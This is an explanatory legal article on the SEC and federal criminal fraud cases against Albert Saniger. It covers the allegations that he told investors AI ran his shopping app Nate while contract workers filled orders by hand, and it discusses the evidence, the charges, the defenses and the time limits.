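# The SEC and SDNY fraud cases against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate

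## Nate, its collapse and the two cases

Nate, Inc. was a New York startup whose shopping app was meant to complete a purchase on any retailer's website with a single tap. Albert Saniger founded it in 2018 and ran it until it closed in January 2023. While raising money, he told investors that artificial intelligence (AI) made the purchases. The US government alleges that for most of that time people made them, mostly contract workers in the Philippines who filled in the checkout pages by hand.

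The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of shares and other investments, sued Saniger for fraud on 9 April 2025. On the same day, federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought criminal charges against him over the same conduct. He pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges in December 2025, as MLex reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The government's claims about what he said and knew remain allegations.

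Lawyers call false or exaggerated claims about a product's or company's use of artificial intelligence "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the older word for overstated environmental claims. Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025), in *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing*, describe the Saniger cases as the first AI washing cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) brought under the Trump administration. The charges are for ordinary fraud, and the same laws would apply if a founder had lied about a business that had nothing to do with AI. AI washing also includes exaggeration that doesn't amount to fraud.

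### The product

Buying something on a phone usually means typing a name, an address and a card number into a small form whose layout varies from shop to shop, and many shoppers give up. In a 2021 interview with Saniger, AlleyWatch, a site that covers New York startups, put the average rate of abandoned shopping carts on mobile at 85.6%, with frustrating checkouts among the most common causes. Nate's business was to fill in the form for the shopper.

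*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who finds a pair of sneakers on a retailer's site, opens Nate and clicks "buy". The app was then supposed to choose the right size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. Nate charged the shopper $1 per purchase and the retailer nothing. The fee also covered a virtual card, a card number that Nate issued for the transaction to protect the shopper's own data. By mid-2021, users could also pay in instalments, send gifts and publish lists of products for friends to follow.

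The ambitious part of Nate's claim was that it worked with "any retailer". When it announced its large funding round in June 2021, it said users could buy from all 2.1 million online stores in the United States, with technology "that navigates the web the way humans would". A service with that reach has to handle checkout pages it hasn't been prepared for, and Nate advertised AI as the way to do this. The service also has to be cheap to run. Software can fill in each extra form for almost nothing, while a worker has to be paid for every one, and Nate had a dollar per order to cover all its costs.

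Saniger came from Amazon's fashion business, according to *Nate Raises $38M to Help Users Buy Anything From Anywhere* (Glover, 2021). He set Nate up as a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in Manhattan. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) dates the app's public launch to July 2020, while Glover puts it in the autumn of that year. Both dates are after the first outside investments that the SEC describes, so those investors bought into a product that the public could not yet try, though Nate had opened the app to a limited set of users, including potential investors.

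### The money

Young companies like Nate fund themselves by selling new shares to venture capital funds in successive rounds. Saniger began looking for investors for the first round, the Seed Round, in spring 2019. The SEC describes two Seed investments of $4 million each, from funds it calls Investor A and Investor B. Investor B wired its money on 27 March 2020 and Investor A on 2 April.

Saniger pitched the much larger Series A round from about February 2021, and Nate had sold roughly $34 million of shares by the time the round closed in June. Investor A put in another $5.4 million, which brought its total investment in Nate to $9.4 million. The Series A and the two Seed investments together make up the $42 million in the SEC's case.

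Other figures are in circulation, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Who gives the figure | Early funding | Series A Round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | $8 million, from two investors | about $34 million | over $42 million |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | no breakdown | no breakdown | more than $40 million |
| Nate, June 2021 | $13 million, by subtraction | $38 million | $51 million |

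Prosecutors say Saniger raised "more than $40 million" "based in part on" his allegedly deceptive statements about AI. The SEC's total is higher, so it is consistent with theirs. The press figure of more than $50 million matches the total in Nate's own announcement, which counted all the equity the company had sold up to then, regardless of why investors bought it.

That leaves a gap of about $9 million between the company's total and the SEC's, which neither explains. Some of it probably comes from smaller early investors, since the SEC writes of Seed investors "including" the two funds, which suggests there were others whose money it did not count. The Series A figures differ by $4 million. Part of that difference may be a private sale by Saniger, if Nate counted it towards the round, but this is a guess.

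According to the SEC's complaint, Saniger sold $3 million of his own Nate shares in June 2021 to Investor D, one of the Series A buyers. Because he was selling existing shares, the money went to him rather than to the company. Founders of promising startups often sell a little stock during a large round, and this is proper if the buyer has been told the truth. The SEC cites the sale as personal profit from the fraud. It is the only such profit identified in the complaint, and it is separate from the $42 million, which went to Nate.

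### From growth to dissolution

At the time of the Series A, Nate claimed that its user base was doubling every six weeks, a pace that would multiply the number of users about four hundred times in a year. The Information, a technology news outlet, later reported that transaction volumes never grew substantially.

In late 2021, Nate offered new customers $50 to spend at selected retailers, including Best Buy and Walmart. Users soon found that they could collect the $50 repeatedly by opening several accounts. Orders surged, then fell back to their previous level when Nate ended the offer around Christmas, according to two people whom The Information described as having direct access to the company's internal transaction data.

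By then Saniger was planning a third sale of shares, the Series B. In June 2022 The Information published an investigation that cast doubt on Nate's AI and reported its use of workers in the Philippines, and Nate could not complete the round. The SEC recounts these events in that order, under a heading about Nate's collapse after the truth came out. The order is not in dispute, but Nate also had other problems. Its transaction volumes were weak, and companies across online retail were cutting staff. The Information's report on Nate's first layoffs, of at least 30 people out of nearly 150, also mentioned a 15% cut in salaried staff at the clothing service Stitch Fix and a cut of about 8% at the resale site StockX. Even if Nate had been honest, it might have struggled to raise money that summer with the same sales.

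Around 30 more people lost their jobs in August, according to *Creators say shopping app Nate ran off with their promised earnings* (Sato, 2022), an article in The Verge that is mostly about influencers who lost earnings. Nate had recruited them to promote the app and paid them in credit that they could spend through Nate but could not withdraw. They earned a 5% commission on purchases that followers made from their lists, plus bonuses such as $500 for bringing in 50 new users. In December 2022 the balances vanished. Libby Rasmussen, who had more than $500 left and meant to spend it on Christmas presents, first heard from Nate that user wallets were having issues. Days later Nate emailed influencers to say that it was going through "unpredictable and turbulent times" and had disabled the credit "for now". Another creator wrote of losing $4,000. Both government cases concern investors rather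 than these influencers.

Nate collapsed within weeks. The Information reported that the company had stopped processing payments and cut most of its staff. According to the SEC, Nate ceased operations in January 2023, when Saniger dismissed all the remaining employees and dissolved the company through an assignment for the benefit of creditors under California law. In this alternative to bankruptcy, a failing company hands its assets to an outside party, who sells them and divides the proceeds among the company's creditors. Shareholders are paid only after creditors.

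Nate's shareholders got nothing from it. The SEC says none of the four investors it describes has recovered any money, and it estimates total investor losses in the tens of millions of dollars. Losses on that scale are not in themselves a sign of fraud, because venture funds expect many of their companies to fail and price that risk into what they pay. The government alleges that Saniger hid from these funds the risk they were taking, so they thought they were financing the growth of a working technology when it had yet to be built.

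### A civil case and a criminal case

Both cases are in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (SDNY). The SEC's civil suit is *SEC v. Saniger*, No. 25-cv-02937, and the criminal prosecution is *United States v. Saniger*, No. 25-cr-00157. Lawyers call such a pair parallel proceedings. The SEC ran its investigation from San Francisco and named one of the investigators and a lawyer from its New York office to lead the case in court (SEC, 2025). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigated the criminal case, and the US Attorney's Office for the district, also known as SDNY, is prosecuting it.

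The SEC can bring a fraud case over a startup whose shares never traded on an exchange. Private companies are exempt from most of the SEC's disclosure rules, but the ban on fraud covers private sales of shares as well as public ones.

The SEC cannot send anyone to prison. It sues much as a private plaintiff would, and it wins if it persuades the jury that its account is more likely true than not. It wants the court to make Saniger give up his gains from the alleged fraud (disgorgement), with interest, and pay a penalty. It also seeks two orders against him. One would bar him from serving as an officer or director of companies that report to the SEC, which in practice are mostly public companies. That might be a mild restriction for a startup founder. The other, broader order would bar him from taking part in the issue or sale of any security, except when trading for his own account, which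 would make it very hard for him to raise venture capital again.

The criminal case against Saniger starts from an indictment, a formal accusation by a grand jury. This panel of citizens hears the prosecutors' evidence and decides whether it justifies a trial. The indictment charges Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. To convict him, prosecutors must convince every juror beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard of proof than the SEC must meet. A judge would then set the sentence. The size of the loss weighs heavily in fraud sentencing, which is one reason the competing totals matter. According to Leiva and colleagues, the DOJ also seeks forfeiture of all proceeds of the alleged crimes.

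A legal deadline may partly explain when the SEC filed its case, though the SEC does not give this as its reason. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and Investor B paid on 27 March 2020. In February 2025 Saniger signed an agreement that paused the time limit for two weeks. Counting from Investor B's payment, the limit would have expired on about 10 April 2025, one day after the SEC filed.

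The two cases can end differently because their standards of proof differ. If a jury acquitted Saniger, the SEC could continue its suit, since evidence that leaves a reasonable doubt may still show that fraud was more likely than not. If a jury convicted him, the conviction would establish much of the SEC's case, because courts do not normally let a defendant in a civil suit dispute facts that a criminal jury has already decided.

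## How orders were filled and what investors were told

Nate told shoppers that software did the work once they had tapped "buy". CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports, citing the indictment, that investors were told custom-built "deep learning models" would buy an item directly from its product page in under three seconds, and that the app could handle 10,000 transactions a day. Deep learning trains a neural network, a program that finds patterns in many examples, so nobody has to write a rule for every case.

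### From tap to checkout

According to the government, Nate sent orders to contractors, usually in the Philippines, who opened the retailer's site and filled in the checkout page by hand. Nate called these workers "purchasing assistants", and prosecutors say it had hundreds of them in a call center there. Shoppers believed their purchases were automated, though a long delay could suggest otherwise. The Information reported that Nate sometimes placed orders hours after the shopper had tapped to buy.

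In October 2021 a tropical storm struck the Philippines and purchases piled up. Saniger then had an employee open a second center in Romania as a backup, according to a passage of the indictment quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025). The backlog is some evidence that workers at the Philippine call center were filling Nate's orders, since a storm there would do little harm to software running on servers elsewhere.

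Saniger acquired AI technology for Nate from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors say it never became able to complete purchases consistently, which leaves open that it sometimes succeeded. *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) quotes the indictment as saying that automating purchases with AI "was always the goal", though "it was never the reality". The prosecutors therefore accept that Saniger meant to build the technology, but accuse him of telling investors that it already worked.

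### Bots and models

Two people with direct knowledge of the technology told The Information that the work was hard because Nate's software had to find particular buttons on a retailer's page, such as the one that adds an item to the cart, and get past trackers that retailers use to spot and block automated visitors. Gizmodo's *CEO Faces Fraud Charge After AI Shopping App Allegedly Found Using Humans* reprints the passage.

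A person can easily find a button by reading its label. Software has to find it in the page's HTML, the code that sets out the text, boxes and buttons, and every shop writes that code differently. A programmer can study one shop's pages and write a script that clicks the element with a certain name, types the street address in a certain box and presses the button below. This is roughly what the SEC means by a bot. Such a script is quick and cheap, but it works only for that shop and only while the page stays the same.

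Saniger himself warned in his pitch deck for the Seed Round that bots "crash every time" a merchant adds a product, changes its design or runs an A/B test, in which a site shows different versions of a page to different visitors. *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that he also presented bots as costly and easy for retailers to detect. They are costly because someone has to write a script for each shop and repair it whenever the shop changes something, and Nate was promising to work on every shopping site.

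A general model would learn what checkout pages have in common from many examples, then use that to work out a new one. Adding another shop would cost almost nothing. That is the business case behind the phrase "fully automated and scalable", which the law firm White & Case quotes from the indictment in *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*. Reading the page would have solved only half of the problem, however, because retailers' defenses against automated visitors would still apply to the model. A contractor typing at a keyboard isn't an automated visitor, which may be one reason Nate kept using contractors for so long.

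According to the indictment, as quoted in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's client alert *The First Real Test* (2026), Saniger assured one investor that Nate was "an intelligent machine" and "not a bot, or a combo of bots". In the fall of 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached, he told his engineers to build the kind of bots he called "dumb bots". The SEC says Nate first processed a significant share of orders without manual work that season, after the Series A Round had closed. From then on, Nate used both bots and contractors.

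The original goal was reasonable. Gizmodo points out that by 2025 Amazon, OpenAI and Google had all introduced AI agents that they marketed as able to shop online. But Saniger described his product as one investors could already use in 2020 and 2021.

### The claims and their dates

The table compares Saniger's main claims with what the government says was true when he made them. The last row comes from the indictment, as described by the law firms Quinn Emanuel and White & Case. The other rows come from the SEC's complaint.

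| When | What investors heard | What the government alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Seed Round, 2019 to spring 2020 | The deck presents a digital assistant "able to transact online without human intervention" | Nate had no functional AI model, and contractors processed the orders |
| Seed Round | Neural networks process an order in 10 seconds on average | Manual processing took substantially longer |
| 28 February 2020 | Success of 93% to 97%, and above 99% on the main sites | People completed virtually all orders by hand |
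| Series A Round, February to June 2021 | The deck describes neural networks that "understand HTML" and shop as consumers do | Nate still had no working AI, and few if any orders went through without manual processing |
| 19 May 2021 | AI powers the app | Three weeks later an employee put the automation rate at "essentially zero" |
| After the press report of June 2022 | People help only with certain tasks and with "edge cases" | Nate had never deployed AI that could automate purchases |

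The evidence behind these rows is uneven. The two decks and the email of 28 February are documents that a jury can read. The SEC says Saniger approved the Seed deck and had final say over the Series A deck, which makes it hard for him to blame a careless colleague. The 10-second claim and the statements in meetings are likely to be harder to prove, because the SEC gives several of them only "in substance" and will probably need witnesses or their notes to show what he told the funds.

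The complaint says manual processing took much longer than 10 seconds but gives no measured time. For a rough comparison, The Information reported that Nate spared its users a minute or two of data entry. A practiced worker might be faster than a shopper on a phone but is unlikely to be six times faster, and the order also had to wait until a worker was free.

The SEC's wording is somewhat inconsistent. For the Seed Round, the complaint states in some paragraphs that people handled "virtually all" orders and in others that they handled all of them. For the Series A, it alternates between "most" and "most, if not all". A company that automated 45% of its orders could truthfully say that most were manual, but its position would be very different from that of a company that automated none. The complaint's basis for the stronger claim is the message behind the "essentially zero" figure.

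All of the claims to investors in the table are in the present tense. If a deck had instead said that Nate was training neural networks to understand HTML, it would have been consistent with nearly everything the government says about the engineering.

### The email of 28 February 2020

While Investor A was checking Nate's claims before investing in the Seed Round, one of its employees asked for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". An accurate answer would show how much Nate relied on people rather than AI.

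In his reply, which the SEC quotes, Saniger wrote that "success ranges from 93% to 97%", "assuming we had a user base that fairly represents the entire world". That range covered "the automation piece only" and excluded other problems, such as a failed credit card or an item out of stock. For Nate's "target audiences and the sites that hold the highest concentration", he gave a figure "above 99%".

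According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders. Investors who believed what they were told would have expected people to step in on 3% to 7% of orders, and on less than 1% at the most important shops.

The condition about credit cards is reasonable, because a declined card doesn't show whether software can fill in a form. But the condition doesn't explain the gap, because an order that a contractor typed in is not a success for "the automation piece".

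The imaginary user base gives Saniger a stronger defense. Nate had not yet opened the app to the public and had few real orders to count, so he could say that he was estimating how the software would perform across a realistic range of shops. But the employee had asked about "today", and the 99% figure was a bolder claim about the audiences Nate was actually targeting. An estimate would also require some working software, and the SEC alleges that Nate had no functional AI model at the time.

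"Success" may also have meant any completed order, whether a person or software entered it. That would explain such numbers, since a competent team of contractors might well complete 95 orders out of 100. But this meaning fits badly with a question about human involvement and an answer about automation. The SEC also says in its public summary of the case that Nate's success rate in completing transactions was lower than Saniger told investors, though it does not give the actual rate.

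In its complaint, the SEC doesn't explain how Saniger arrived at the percentages, and it replaces part of the email between the two sets of figures with an ellipsis. In the opening summary, it also says he claimed an "automation rate" above 90%, a phrase that does not appear in the quoted passage. The paraphrase is natural, but his lawyers will probably hold the SEC to his actual words.

More than fifteen months later, on 11 June 2021, an employee who worked on automation told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". This is strong evidence of the state of the product in the month the Series A closed, because someone in a position to know put the figure in writing to Saniger himself.

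The conversation is weaker evidence of what Saniger knew earlier. He had been pitching the Series A since February and had emailed Investor A well before the conversation. For those dates, the SEC relies on regular updates from his engineering leads, who told him at various times that they had not yet developed working AI. The complaint says the employee "confirmed" the rate for him, which suggests he had heard it before, but we would need the rest of the conversation to know.

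### Demonstrations, the "VIP" list and the dashboard

An employee of Investor A, a fund, made a test purchase with the app before the fund paid for its Seed shares, and the purchase appeared to work. According to the SEC, Saniger required engineers to be on standby during demonstrations, and they and others completed the test purchases by hand.

Because investors might also try the app later on their own, Saniger allegedly gave the engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their orders promptly. The Information, in a passage that Gizmodo reprints, described an order by Paul Hudson of the investment firm Glade Brook. When Hudson went to buy Levi's jeans through Nate, Saniger alerted colleagues in a Slack channel whose name began with "vip" that a transaction needed processing right away. CBS News reports from the indictment that he also had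 staff put investors' orders first after the storm of October 2021. The funds therefore probably never noticed the backlog.

These arrangements worked because someone making a test purchase sees the order go through but cannot tell whether a worker or a program completed it. To find out, an investor would need the company's records of how it filled its orders.

Nate tracked its automation rate on an internal "automation rate dashboard". Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and gave false reasons for doing so, including that the data was a "trade secret". That explanation is less plausible if the rate was close to zero while Saniger was telling investors it was above 90%. Otherwise it would be plausible, because startups often limit who can see their most important numbers and competitors would want to know a real automation rate.

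The SEC says that Saniger also ordered the automation engineers not to report the AI's progress to other employees, and that most of the staff could not see how far the work had got. Many people at Nate may therefore have repeated the AI story in good faith. The contractors posed a greater risk of exposure, since hundreds of them could mention their employer online. According to White & Case, the indictment alleges that Saniger had them remove any reference to Nate from their social media.

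Prosecutors say that while funds were doing their checks, Saniger repeatedly told them the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases" in which the AI failed. That exception would have given an explanation to any investor who came across a contractor. Both sides therefore agree that people handled some orders, and the dispute is about how many.

### The June 2022 investigation and Nate's response

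The Information published its investigation almost three years before the government brought charges. Its reporter, Malique Morris, cites only anonymous sources for Nate's methods. Two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices said that workers in the Philippines entered the data for a significant portion of the transactions in 2021. A person with direct knowledge of the fundraising talks said that Nate had not disclosed this to at least some of the investors it approached. The article also reported that Nate handled between 60% and 100% of its transactions manually throughout 2021, a figure that TechSpot attributes to the outlet's sources.

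The dates mostly reconcile this with the government's account, in which software's share of orders was "effectively zero", even though a 60% manual share means software handled 40%. The Slack message is from June 2021, and the bots arrived that fall. Both accounts would hold if the manual share was near 100% for the first half of the year and fell towards 60% once the bots were running. This is an inference, because the published range has no monthly breakdown. If the low point of 60% came in the spring, the two accounts would be hard to reconcile.

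Prosecutors say Nate's automation rate was effectively zero while the company was claiming to use AI. But they also say bots were automating some transactions from the fall of 2021, when Nate was still making that claim. The automation rate usually means the share of orders completed without a person entering the purchase. By that definition, it can't have stayed at zero, unless "automation" meant only automation by AI. The discrepancy makes little difference to the Seed and Series A investors, who had all invested by then, but it matters more for what Saniger told the funds he approached afterwards.

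The article supports the government's account, but the two may not be fully independent, because former employees who spoke to a reporter in 2022 may also have spoken to the FBI later. The emails and Slack messages do not depend on anyone's memory.

Saniger responded to the article in what he told investors. According to the indictment, as Quinn Emanuel quote it, he said that Nate "only relied on 'humans-in-the-loop'" for payments risk, labeling data, training the AI by reinforcement learning (in which a program improves by trial and error) and completing purchases in certain "edge cases". "Humans-in-the-loop" is a standard industry term for people who check or correct an AI system's work.

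Much of that list is ordinary practice. Many AI companies pay people to label data and check results, and a worker who completes a checkout by hand produces an example a model could learn from. Some of Nate's contractors may have served that purpose. The word "only" is harder to defend, because by The Information's figures people had completed at least 60% of the previous year's purchases, too many to be edge cases. However, the government doesn't say what share of orders people completed in mid-2022, and the bots may have been doing more by then.

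Saniger and Nate have said little publicly since the charges. Combs couldn't immediately reach either of them in April 2025, and CBS News asked Saniger for comment but printed none. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, but a plea doesn't have to include an alternative account of how Nate filled its orders.

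## What the government must prove

To win either case, the government must prove that Saniger's claims about Nate were false or misleading when he made them, that they mattered to investors, and that he was at fault in making them. The charges differ mainly in how much fault they require.

### The charges

Both cases rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which bans deception in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and on Rule 10b-5, the SEC regulation that implements it. The rule covers untrue or misleadingly incomplete statements, schemes to defraud, and fraudulent courses of business. The SEC also alleges violations of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers similar conduct by people who offer or sell securities. Prosecutors also charge wire fraud, a scheme to obtain money or property by deception using interstate or international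 electronic communications.

| Charge | Case | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Civil | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(1): scheme to defraud | Civil | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3): obtaining money by untrue statements; fraudulent course of business | Civil | Negligence is enough |
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Criminal | Willful violation |
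| Wire fraud | Criminal | Intent to defraud |

All of these laws apply to private companies. Section 10(b) covers securities registered on an exchange and "any security not so registered". The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing Related Securities Fraud* (2025) highlights this point in the Saniger cases because executives of private companies often overlook it. The law exempts startups from most disclosure rules partly because professional investors can ask their own questions, which works only if the answers are honest.

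### The elements and the allegations behind them

To prove that Saniger made false statements, the government has the two pitch decks, the February 2020 email and what he told funds in meetings. The Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2011) that only the person with "ultimate authority" over a statement counts as its maker under Rule 10b-5. The SEC alleges that Saniger had "ultimate authority" over the Series A deck.

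The staged demonstrations support the scheme charges. If engineers secretly completed a test purchase to make an investor think software had done it, the demonstration was deceptive even if Saniger said nothing. The SEC could therefore win on the demonstrations even if jurors found the decks' wording ambiguous.

One of the SEC's allegations is weaker. The SEC faults Saniger for not correcting his earlier claims when he approached Investors A and B again for the Series A Round. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, though a half-truth can. The SEC describes no new statement specifically to Investor B in that round, so it would have to show that B received the general Series A claims, or that Saniger's Seed Round claims were still misleading B a year later.

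A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information available. The SEC alleges that the claim about neural networks mattered because it shaped investors' understanding of how advanced and scalable the technology was. That is plausible because Nate charged a dollar per order and, without automation, would have to pay a worker for each one. Before investing, Investor A asked how often people had to step in, which is also good evidence of materiality because it shows that a real investor cared about this.

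The government can easily show the link to a sale of securities, because the funds bought Nate shares. Section 17(a)(2) also requires the defendant to "obtain money or property" through the untrue statement. Most of the money went to Nate, and judges in the Manhattan court have disagreed about whether a payment to the defendant's company is enough. This problem does not arise for Saniger's $3 million sale of his own shares to Investor D.

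Wire fraud also requires an electronic communication that crossed a state or national border. Emails to investors or bank transfers from them could meet this requirement, depending on where each one started and ended.

### Knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Fraud requires a state of mind that lawyers call scienter. In SEC cases, scienter includes recklessness, which federal courts describe as an extreme departure from ordinary care by a speaker who knew of the danger of misleading people or could hardly have missed it. If jurors thought Saniger had honestly misunderstood his engineers, the SEC could still win on the two provisions that require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, by showing that a careful chief executive would have checked.

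The SEC's main evidence that Saniger knew his automation claims were false is the updates from his engineering leads, but the SEC dates their warnings only to "various times" between 2019 and 2022. To prove he knew at the time of the Seed Round, it will probably need testimony from engineers or messages from that period. The alleged secrecy around the automation dashboard also suggests he knew, since he would have had less reason to hide a high automation rate.

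Prosecutors must prove more than carelessness, and must do so beyond a reasonable doubt. If jurors thought it 70% likely that Saniger knew in February 2020 that contractors were placing nearly all the orders, that would be enough for the SEC to prove he knew, but not for the prosecutors. Prosecutors could still win a conviction on the Series A Round, where the evidence that he knew is stronger.

Saniger's sincere hope of building the technology would not be a complete defense. Judges in the Southern District of New York often tell juries that good faith is a defense to fraud, but that believing a company will eventually succeed does not excuse knowingly making false statements to raise money.

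A criminal jury may not hold it against Saniger if he declines to testify, but a jury in a federal civil case generally may draw an unfavorable conclusion if he refuses to answer questions because the answers could incriminate him. He may have to choose between weakening his defense against the SEC and giving prosecutors testimony they can use.

### Puffery and the Delaware ruling

Saniger pleaded not guilty, MLex reported, and no other position he has taken in court has been publicly reported. He argued to investors in 2022 that Nate relied on people only for certain tasks. Lawyers who write about AI lawsuits have discussed puffery and claims about the future as general defenses. The other arguments considered below are inferences from the allegations.

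Puffery is promotional talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The consulting firm Keystone suggests that calling a company "AI-driven" may be puffery, but that adding specific claims changes the analysis. Lawyers at Akerman, writing in the legal news service Law360, consider puffery a well-suited defense for statements about what AI can do, which tend to be aspirational. They concede that it won't protect statements that come with hard metrics or are made close in time to data suggesting the opposite.

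On that approach, some of Saniger's language is probably safe. "Intelligent automation", a phrase from the Series A deck, could describe almost any software, and the Seed deck's promise of an assistant that "can buy anything, anywhere" sounds like a slogan. "Without human intervention", the 10-second processing time and the 93% to 97% success range are different, because an investor could check them against Nate's order records.

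The claim that neural networks "understand HTML" is harder to classify. A January review of AI securities cases in Law360 (2026) describes a suit over self-driving cars in which claims with technical terms survived an early challenge while plain-English versions of the same idea did not. The reviewers attribute this to judges' hesitation to assess specialized terms before hearing evidence. That hesitation would help the government keep the HTML claim in the case, but at trial the government would still have to show through Nate's engineers what the software could do.

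According to the Daily Journal, a federal court in California dismissed claims about autonomous driving in *Lamontagne v. Tesla* because many of the statements were puffery, came with adequate warnings or fell under a legal safe harbor for predictions. Saniger cannot use that safe harbor because Congress limited it to private lawsuits involving companies that file public reports with the SEC.

A case from Delaware, where Nate was incorporated, is closer to his situation. In *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*, Kathaleen McCormick (2026) ruled on 24 April for an investor who had lent $250,000 to Movado, a startup with an app for muscle and joint problems. McCormick heads the Court of Chancery, the state's main business court. Movado's founders, a brother and sister, had sent the investor a deck advertising a "fully autonomous exercise coach" that used computer vision and deep learning.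 The sister admitted under oath that Movado had no working product at the time and that its autonomous platform was only a "vision".

McCormick rejected the founders' argument that their statements were forward-looking, because the deck described the app in the present tense and didn't warn that it was unfinished. She found the claims material because they concerned the fundamental capabilities of Movado's only product. The brother said he was "not a technical person", but she held that anyone in his position who was asking investors for millions would at least know whether the technology worked. She found him at least reckless and granted judgment on the fraud claim without a trial.

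Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) treats the decision as a sign that Delaware courts won't always dismiss AI washing as puffery. That is a fair reading of the result, but McCormick never used the word "puffery". The founders represented themselves, and the sister's testimony had settled the main factual question. The ruling also applies Delaware fraud law, which does not bind the federal court in Manhattan. The government can use it mainly as an example of how a judge might read a startup's deck, since Nate's decks also used the present tense.

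A spoken claim can count as fraud if it is specific enough. In *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery*, Weinstein, Richter and Epstein discuss another Delaware decision, from March 2026, in which a magistrate declined to dismiss fraud claims based on oral statements. With Saniger's spoken claims, puffery is less of a problem for the government than proving what he said.

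### Other defenses

Saniger told investors that the app already worked, which makes it harder to argue that he was describing technology Nate was still building. Prosecutors do accept that automation was his goal, and investors in a first round know that much of what they are paying for doesn't exist yet. In August 2026 a California jury convicted another founder, Japheth Dillman, on similar facts. He had falsely told investors that his company's automated trading platform was up and running, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*.

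The conditions in the February 2020 email give Saniger a better argument, at least in the criminal case, because he could claim that he was giving an estimate and that Investor A should have noticed. The SEC argues that the email as a whole implied that most purchases needed no human involvement. A technically accurate statement can still be fraudulent if it misleads. The best evidence for either side would be a record of how he arrived at the percentages. If he took them from engineers' tests, jurors might doubt that he meant to deceive. If no such tests existed, the conditions would look more like an attempt to disguise a deception.

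Nate's bots do little to help Saniger's defense for the first two rounds, because the company deployed them only after those investors had paid. They matter more for the planned Series B Round, because by then software was completing a significant share of orders. Saniger could argue that investors cared whether purchases were automated, not whether the software counted as AI. The government could point to his own warnings that bots crash whenever a shop changes its site. The Series B Round failed, but Section 17(a) covers offers as well as completed sales, and prosecutors can charge a wire fraud scheme that raised no money. But the SEC identifies no specific false statement made to a Series B investor.

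The investors were professionals who tested the app and asked about its failure rate before investing. In a private fraud suit, investors usually have to show that they justifiably relied on what the defendant told them. The SEC and prosecutors don't, so showing that a fund could have investigated further is not in itself a defense. Saniger could still argue that automation wasn't material because none of the funds insisted on seeing the order data. But the government alleges that he rigged the tests, gave a false answer about the failure rate and restricted access to the data. In the Movado case, McCormick rejected a diligence argument because the investor had made his inquiries long after lending the money.

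Finally, Saniger might argue that the funds got what they paid for, shares in a real company with real engineers. The Supreme Court largely ruled out this argument for wire fraud in *Kousisis v. United States* in May 2025. It held that someone who obtains money through material lies can be guilty even if they didn't intend the victim to lose money overall.

### The time limit

The SEC sued about a day before its five-year deadline for seeking penalties over Investor B's payment. The Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the five years run from the fraud, even if the SEC discovers it later. Saniger agreed to pause that period for two weeks, so the SEC can seek penalties for conduct since about 26 March 2020. Without the pause, the cutoff would have been 9 April 2020, and both of the $4 million Seed investments would have been too old for penalties.

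The other claims have different time limits. The dates in the last column are calculated from the filing date, assuming that no other agreement or rule paused those limits.

| Claim | Limit | Reaches back to about |
|---|---|---|
| SEC penalties | 5 years | 26 March 2020 |
| SEC disgorgement for negligence | 5 years | 26 March 2020 |
| SEC disgorgement for fraud with scienter | 10 years | Before Nate existed |
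| SEC injunctions and bars | 10 years | Before Nate existed |
| Criminal securities fraud | 6 years | 9 April 2019 |
| Wire fraud | 5 years | 9 April 2020 |

A penalty claim based only on the February 2020 email would be about four weeks late if the violation was complete when Saniger sent the email, but on time if it was complete only when Investor A bought shares on 2 April. The SEC has more time to seek disgorgement and bars, because Congress excluded time a defendant spends outside the United States from the filing deadline for those remedies, and Saniger now lives in Barcelona.

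The time limit for wire fraud may leave a gap in the criminal case. Both Seed payments arrived before 9 April 2020, so prosecutors probably need a later communication to support the wire fraud count. The Series A Round, which Saniger pitched in 2021, would provide many. Prosecutors could still tell jurors about the Seed Round as an earlier part of the same scheme, and the securities fraud count covers that round anyway.

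### Remedies and maximum sentences

The SEC has not said how much it wants in disgorgement or penalties. Since *Liu v. SEC* (2020), disgorgement generally cannot exceed a wrongdoer's net profits, so the SEC would struggle to make Saniger personally repay the $42 million that went to Nate. The $3 million he received for his own shares is the obvious target. The court can impose a penalty in addition to disgorgement, and can set it higher if the fraud caused substantial losses.

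Besides the ban on taking part in securities offerings, the SEC is seeking a bar on serving as a director or officer, which Leiva and colleagues describe as a lifetime bar, and a permanent injunction against further violations of the antifraud laws. Those laws already apply to Saniger, but violating them under an injunction could also put him in contempt of court.

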